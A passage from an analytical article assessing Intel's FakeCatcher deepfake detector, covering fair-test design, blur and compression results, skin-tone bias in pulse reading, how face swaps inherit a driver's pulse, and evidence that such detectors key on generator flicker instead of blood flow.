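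Newer generators make the problem harder because they can create a whole video from a text description, without any real footage. *面部动作分析识别深度伪造准确率超95%* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test on videos from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. A team that included the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany made the videos to evaluate its own detector. Existing detectors did little better than chance, while the new one identified almost 95% of the fakes. The new detector was trained on over 450 hours of real video showing how faces normally move during speech, and it flags movements that differ from this. Like Intel's test, this one was run by the detector's developers, and the report gives no false alarm rate. The existing detectors' poor results are still a reason to include such videos in any new test of FakeCatcher.

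### What a fair test of FakeCatcher would need

Intel would first have to freeze the version being tested and describe it, including its segment length, its threshold and whether it uses gaze. The testers would then choose videos that Intel had never seen, preferably ones made after that version was finished. The fakes should include face swaps, lip-synced clips and fully generated people. If Intel does not claim to detect fakes that change only the voice, the testers should score those separately.

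The real videos should come from the same platforms as the fakes and have the same lengths and compression, or the detector could score well by recognising file quality. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, found that ordinary JPEG compression can significantly reduce detectors' performance on still images. The test should also include genuine clips that people have accused of being fake, since newsrooms will be asked about those. The inventors' test on internet videos had about 28 real videos, but measuring a false alarm rate near 15% to within three percentage points would take about 540.

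The results should give false alarms and missed fakes separately, along with the number of videos the system could not score. Incode rejected some of the Purdue videos because it found no face or too small a face, and FakeCatcher also needs a visible face. To test Demir's defence directly, the researchers would give the flagged clips to human checkers and record how long the checkers took and how many false alarms they corrected. The checkers should see what the product displays, because fact-checkers told WITNESS that they often find a detector's confidence scores hard to interpret.

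## When real faces lack a readable pulse and fakes have one

FakeCatcher's method assumes that a camera can detect the pulse in a real face and that making a fake scrambles it. But poor video can hide the pulse, and a good face swap can preserve it.

### Blurred video

Ciftci and colleagues blurred the Celeb-DF test videos with two standard filters to test how much loss of image quality the published model could tolerate. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a median filter replaces it with their middle value. A larger filter covers a wider square of pixels and removes more detail.

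| Filter size in pixels | Accuracy with Gaussian blur | Accuracy with median filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 91.50% | 91.50% |
| 3 × 3 | 91.31% | 88.41% |
| 5 × 5 | 88.61% | 83.01% |
| 7 × 7 | 85.13% | 71.42% |
| 9 × 9 | 70.84% | 65.44% |
| 11 × 11 | 65.44% | 65.25% |

The largest filters cut accuracy to about 65%, most likely because the model called almost every video fake once the filters had removed the detail. Calling every video in this test fake would probably give 340 correct verdicts out of 518, or 65.6%, and the three lowest scores in the table correspond to 339, 339 and 338 correct verdicts.

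This could explain the BBC's false alarms if its clips were pixelated. But blur and pixelation degrade video differently, and the BBC tested Intel's product, not the published model.

Ciftci and colleagues argue that such heavy blur changes a picture so much that its authenticity no longer matters. A viewer may still care whether the picture is real, and when a detector has lost its signal, a result of "no verdict" would be better than "fake".

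It is also a little odd that blur harms detection so much, because the pulse signal is an average over a patch of skin, which blurring should barely change. Where colour leaks from one patch into the next, it should make the signals from neighbouring parts of the face more similar, which ought to make fakes look real. Perhaps blur makes the facial landmarks harder to track, so that the patches shift on the face, or perhaps the network relies on fine noise that blur removes.

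### Compression, light, heart rate and skin tone

For most other conditions, the best measurements come from programs that read heart rates from video. These results show when the pulse is hard to measure, but they are not tests of FakeCatcher.

For *The reliability of remote photoplethysmography under low illumination and elevated heart rates* (2025), Acharya, Saakyan and colleagues filmed 45 people sitting still in bright and dim light, before and after exercise. They ran eight rPPG methods on these recordings and on two older datasets. The chrominance method, which supplies FakeCatcher's signals, missed the true heart rate by an average of 1.8 beats per minute on the new high-definition recordings. On one of the older datasets, filmed at 640 by 480 pixels, it missed by 10.2, which was no better than always guessing the average heart rate (9.7). The recordings also differ in camera, frame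 rate and lighting, so resolution may explain only part of the gap.

Heavy compression cut the AUC of Harraq's chrominance detector from 0.998 to 0.857 on talking-face fakes, which animate a single photograph. Retraining on compressed video raised it to 0.931. The rebuilt version of FakeCatcher's sequel also did much worse on compressed video.

Acharya and colleagues tested eight methods at 830 lux and 140 lux, and none did significantly worse in the dimmer light. On one of the older datasets, four of the eight did worse in natural light than in studio light, which suggests that unsteady light is a bigger problem than weak light. However, the new recordings came from a camera with a large sensor, and a phone or webcam might perform worse in dim light.

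Fast heart rates reduced accuracy more. Among 21 people whose pulse averaged below 80 beats per minute at rest and above 80 after exercise, five of the eight methods were significantly less accurate at the higher rate. The typical error rose by only about 0.7 beats per minute for the chrominance method, but by more than 13 for one neural network trained on a different dataset.

The largest differences are between skin tones. Melanin absorbs light, so darker skin reflects less of it to the camera, and the pulse signal is weaker relative to the noise. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi, 2025) cites a comparison that used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very fair skin) to type VI (the darkest). Chrominance methods missed the heart rate by 5.2 beats per minute on types I to III and by 14.1 on types V and VI. For neural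 networks, the error rose from 6.0 to 9.5. Another analysis cited in the paper found an error of 4.23 for types I to V and 13.58 for type VI. Acharya and colleagues filmed only people with skin types I to III, so their reassuring result on dim light may not hold for darker skin.

It is uncertain how much these problems affect FakeCatcher. It needs signals that are consistent across the face, not an exact heart rate, and Ciftci and colleagues argue that this consistency survives in low-quality real videos. But if noise hides the pulse, signals from different parts of a real face will no longer be consistent, and the model treats inconsistency as a sign of a fake. The most likely result is more false alarms for people with dark skin, especially in poor video.

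The FakeCatcher paper gives no accuracy by skin tone, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. In VentureBeat's launch report, Forrester Research analyst Rowan Curran said the detector could be a significant step forward, but only if its accuracy did not depend on things like skin tone, lighting and the amount of visible skin.

### How a face swap inherits a pulse

Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, tested the belief that fakes have no pulse. The team, from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin, filmed 12 people in a studio with even white light and a high-resolution camera. Some participants also wore an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The researchers made 858 face swaps from these recordings with the usual encoder-decoder method, and 32 more with DeepFaceLive, an open-source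 program that swaps faces in real time.

To read a heart rate, the researchers tracked the average colour of the whole face over 10 seconds, subtracted any rhythms that also appeared in the background, and took the strongest remaining rhythm between 42 and 180 beats per minute. In the real videos, the result differed from the contact sensors by an average of 1.80 beats per minute. For the fakes, they compared it with the heart rate of the person in the driver video, and the average difference was 1.85 beats per minute for their own swaps and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive. For comparison, always guessing the average heart rate gave errors of nearly 10 beats per minute on the resting videos of Acharya and colleagues.

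The heart rate in the fakes also tended to rise and fall with the driver's. On a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, the median correlation was 0.55 for the team's own swaps and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive.

Fakes probably pick up the driver's pulse because a face-swap program has to copy the lighting of the driver video, or the new face would look pasted on. The program redraws each frame from the matching driver frame. When the driver's skin darkens very slightly with a heartbeat, the program copies some of that change to the new face, as it would any other small change in shade. The forger also leaves some of the driver's skin around the edge of the swapped area. Seibold and colleagues averaged over the whole face, so their figures do not show how much of the pulse came from each source.

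The driver's pulse is usually weaker in the fake. In one recording, the driver's heart beat 59 times a minute, and the background contained an unrelated flicker at about 150 a minute. In the real face the pulse was twice as strong as the flicker, but in the fake one the two were about equally strong.

These results refute Demir's statement that deepfakes contain "no pulse information". They are weaker evidence against FakeCatcher, which the German team did not run. FakeCatcher compares 32 parts of the face, and a fake could have the right average pulse but the wrong pattern across the skin. But if a swap copies the driver's shading patch by patch, some of the pattern may be copied too.

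Seibold and colleagues think local patterns of blood flow can still expose a good fake. In a first trial, they trained a neural network on maps of blood flow across the face and got an AUC of 87.4%. They describe the result as preliminary and give no false alarm rate. The result also does not show that the network used blood flow, since the maps can contain other traces of the swap.

The team suggests that earlier researchers failed to find heartbeats in deepfakes because the quality of their videos was too poor. In real studio recordings, the measured heart rate typically varied by 2.8 to 5.0 beats per minute over time. In real videos from public datasets, it varied by 6.9 to 8.3. The people in those videos were also at rest, so some of the readings were probably wrong. Yet FakeCatcher's inventors reported accuracies above 90% on public datasets, which is hard to explain if the model depends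 on a clear pulse.

### What FakeCatcher may be detecting

The best clue is the inventors' frequency test. Frequencies above any human heart rate separated real clips from fakes better than the ordinary heart-rate band did, partly because the upper band is five times as wide and contains more information. But adding all the lower frequencies to the upper band raised the score only from 94.92% to 95.15%, which would mean about three more correct verdicts out of 1,320.

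Another test by Ciftci and colleagues raises similar doubts. When they applied feature scaling to the signals before comparing the pairs, accuracy fell from 99.39% to 59.03%. Such rescaling normally changes the size of a signal's swings but not its rhythm, so two cheeks that brighten together still do so afterwards. The paired test therefore seems to have depended heavily on the size of the swings, not just on whether parts of the face agreed. The final network may work differently, because it uses maps whose values the model has already rescaled.

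Seibold and colleagues cite the frequency test as a sign that pulse-based detectors may rely on "non-physiological cues", such as noise or flaws in the background. The inventors' explanation is closer to this than Intel's marketing would suggest. Their paper *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?* treats the patterns in the pulse signals as a projection of the generator's "residuals", the small traces it leaves in a video. Their method could identify the generator behind a fake with 93.39% accuracy. The traces could distinguish one generator from another, which a missing pulse alone would hardly do.

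In both explanations, the detector picks up traces left by the generator. They differ on whether it helps to look for those traces in skin. Running the same model on the background behind the speaker would be one way to test this. Ciftci and colleagues chose not to run theirs on whole frames because "there is no biological signal in the background". But the lack of a signal would have made the background a useful control, since a high score there would have shown that the model could succeed without blood flow.

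### Demir's claim that nobody could outwit it

According to VentureBeat's paraphrase, Demir said at the launch that nobody could currently outwit FakeCatcher. One reason Demir gave was that FakeCatcher's pulse extraction is not differentiable, so a generator cannot be trained directly against it by calculating how small changes to the fake would alter the detector's score. A forger could try to train a differentiable imitation of the extraction step, but Demir said this would take huge PPG datasets, and that the existing ones covered only 30 to 40 people.

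Demir overstated the second reason. Bondarenko and colleagues list several datasets from before 2022 with 100 or more people, including one from 2016 with 140. These are still small for training a neural network, so Demir was right that data was scarce.

The inventors, Ciftci and colleagues, treated the obstacle as temporary in a paper published two years before the launch. They proposed a "BioGAN", a generator that would learn to produce realistic pulse signals because a second network would penalise its errors. They wrote that developing it "puts an expiration date on this work", although they expected the mathematics to be difficult. According to Seibold and colleagues, two of them, Ciftci and Yin, had already worked on synthetic faces with pulse signals in 2019.

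Both of Demir's reasons concern a forger who deliberately trains a generator to imitate a pulse. They do not apply to a face swap that carries over the driver's pulse by accident. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a pulse carried over this way is enough to fool FakeCatcher.

### Fakes made from a single photograph

Talking-face fakes have no driver video from which to inherit a pulse, so they should be the easiest fakes for a blood-flow detector to catch.

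*PulseGuard*, from July 2026, tests this idea with a neural network designed to recover the pulse and a small classifier applied to its output. Its AUC was 0.826 across seven talking-face generators, ranging from 0.937 on the easiest to 0.617 on the hardest, and averaged 0.754 on generators left out of training. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Complementary rPPG-Derived and Lip-Region Frequency Cues for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection*, then added a measure of the texture around the lips, which raised the AUC to 0.891, or 0.798 on generators left out of training. Neither paper claims that its detector measures a heartbeat.

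In November 2026, Harraq reported strong evidence that detectors of this kind mostly do not rely on a pulse. On talking-face fakes, the simple chrominance signal did better than the network designed to recover the pulse, which scored 0.869. If detection depended on the pulse, the network should have done better, because it recovers the pulse more accurately. Harraq also ran a control missing from the FakeCatcher paper by testing the background, which scored 0.998, the same as the face.

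Other experiments suggested that the detector relied on fast flicker. Detection scored 0.992 with frequencies above the heart-rate band and 0.943 with those within it. When Harraq added an artificial pulse to the signals from fakes, the detector classified 2.5% of them as real, up from 2.0%. Adding very fast flicker to the signals from real videos made it classify 99.8% of them as fake.

To find out where the flicker came from, Harraq used a program called LivePortrait to regenerate 199 real videos from their own frames. When LivePortrait animated only the first frame of each video, a detector could tell the results from the originals with an AUC of up to 0.931. The AUC fell to 0.582, close to chance, when LivePortrait rebuilt each frame from itself. Harraq hypothesizes that a program animating a still picture makes small colour errors in every frame, and that nothing keeps those errors consistent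 between frames.

The face does matter for face swaps, which are closer to what FakeCatcher's inventors tested. The chrominance signal scored 0.888 on the face and 0.720 on the background, which is mostly real footage. But heart-rate frequencies alone scored only 0.547 on these swaps and 0.500, no better than guessing, on FaceForensics++.

These experiments used one signal averaged over the face, so they could not measure agreement between 32 parts of it. FakeCatcher may therefore get more information from the pulse than Harraq's detectors did. If FakeCatcher does depend mainly on flicker, it might still catch a fake with a convincing pulse but miss one whose colours are steadier from frame to frame, even if the generator wasn't designed to evade pulse detection. It could also wrongly flag real videos that flicker because of their lighting or processing.

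None of these studies tested videos generated entirely from a text description. Such videos have no driver whose pulse could carry over. But many text-to-video programs generate a series of frames together instead of animating one photograph, so the flicker that Harraq found may be weaker or absent.
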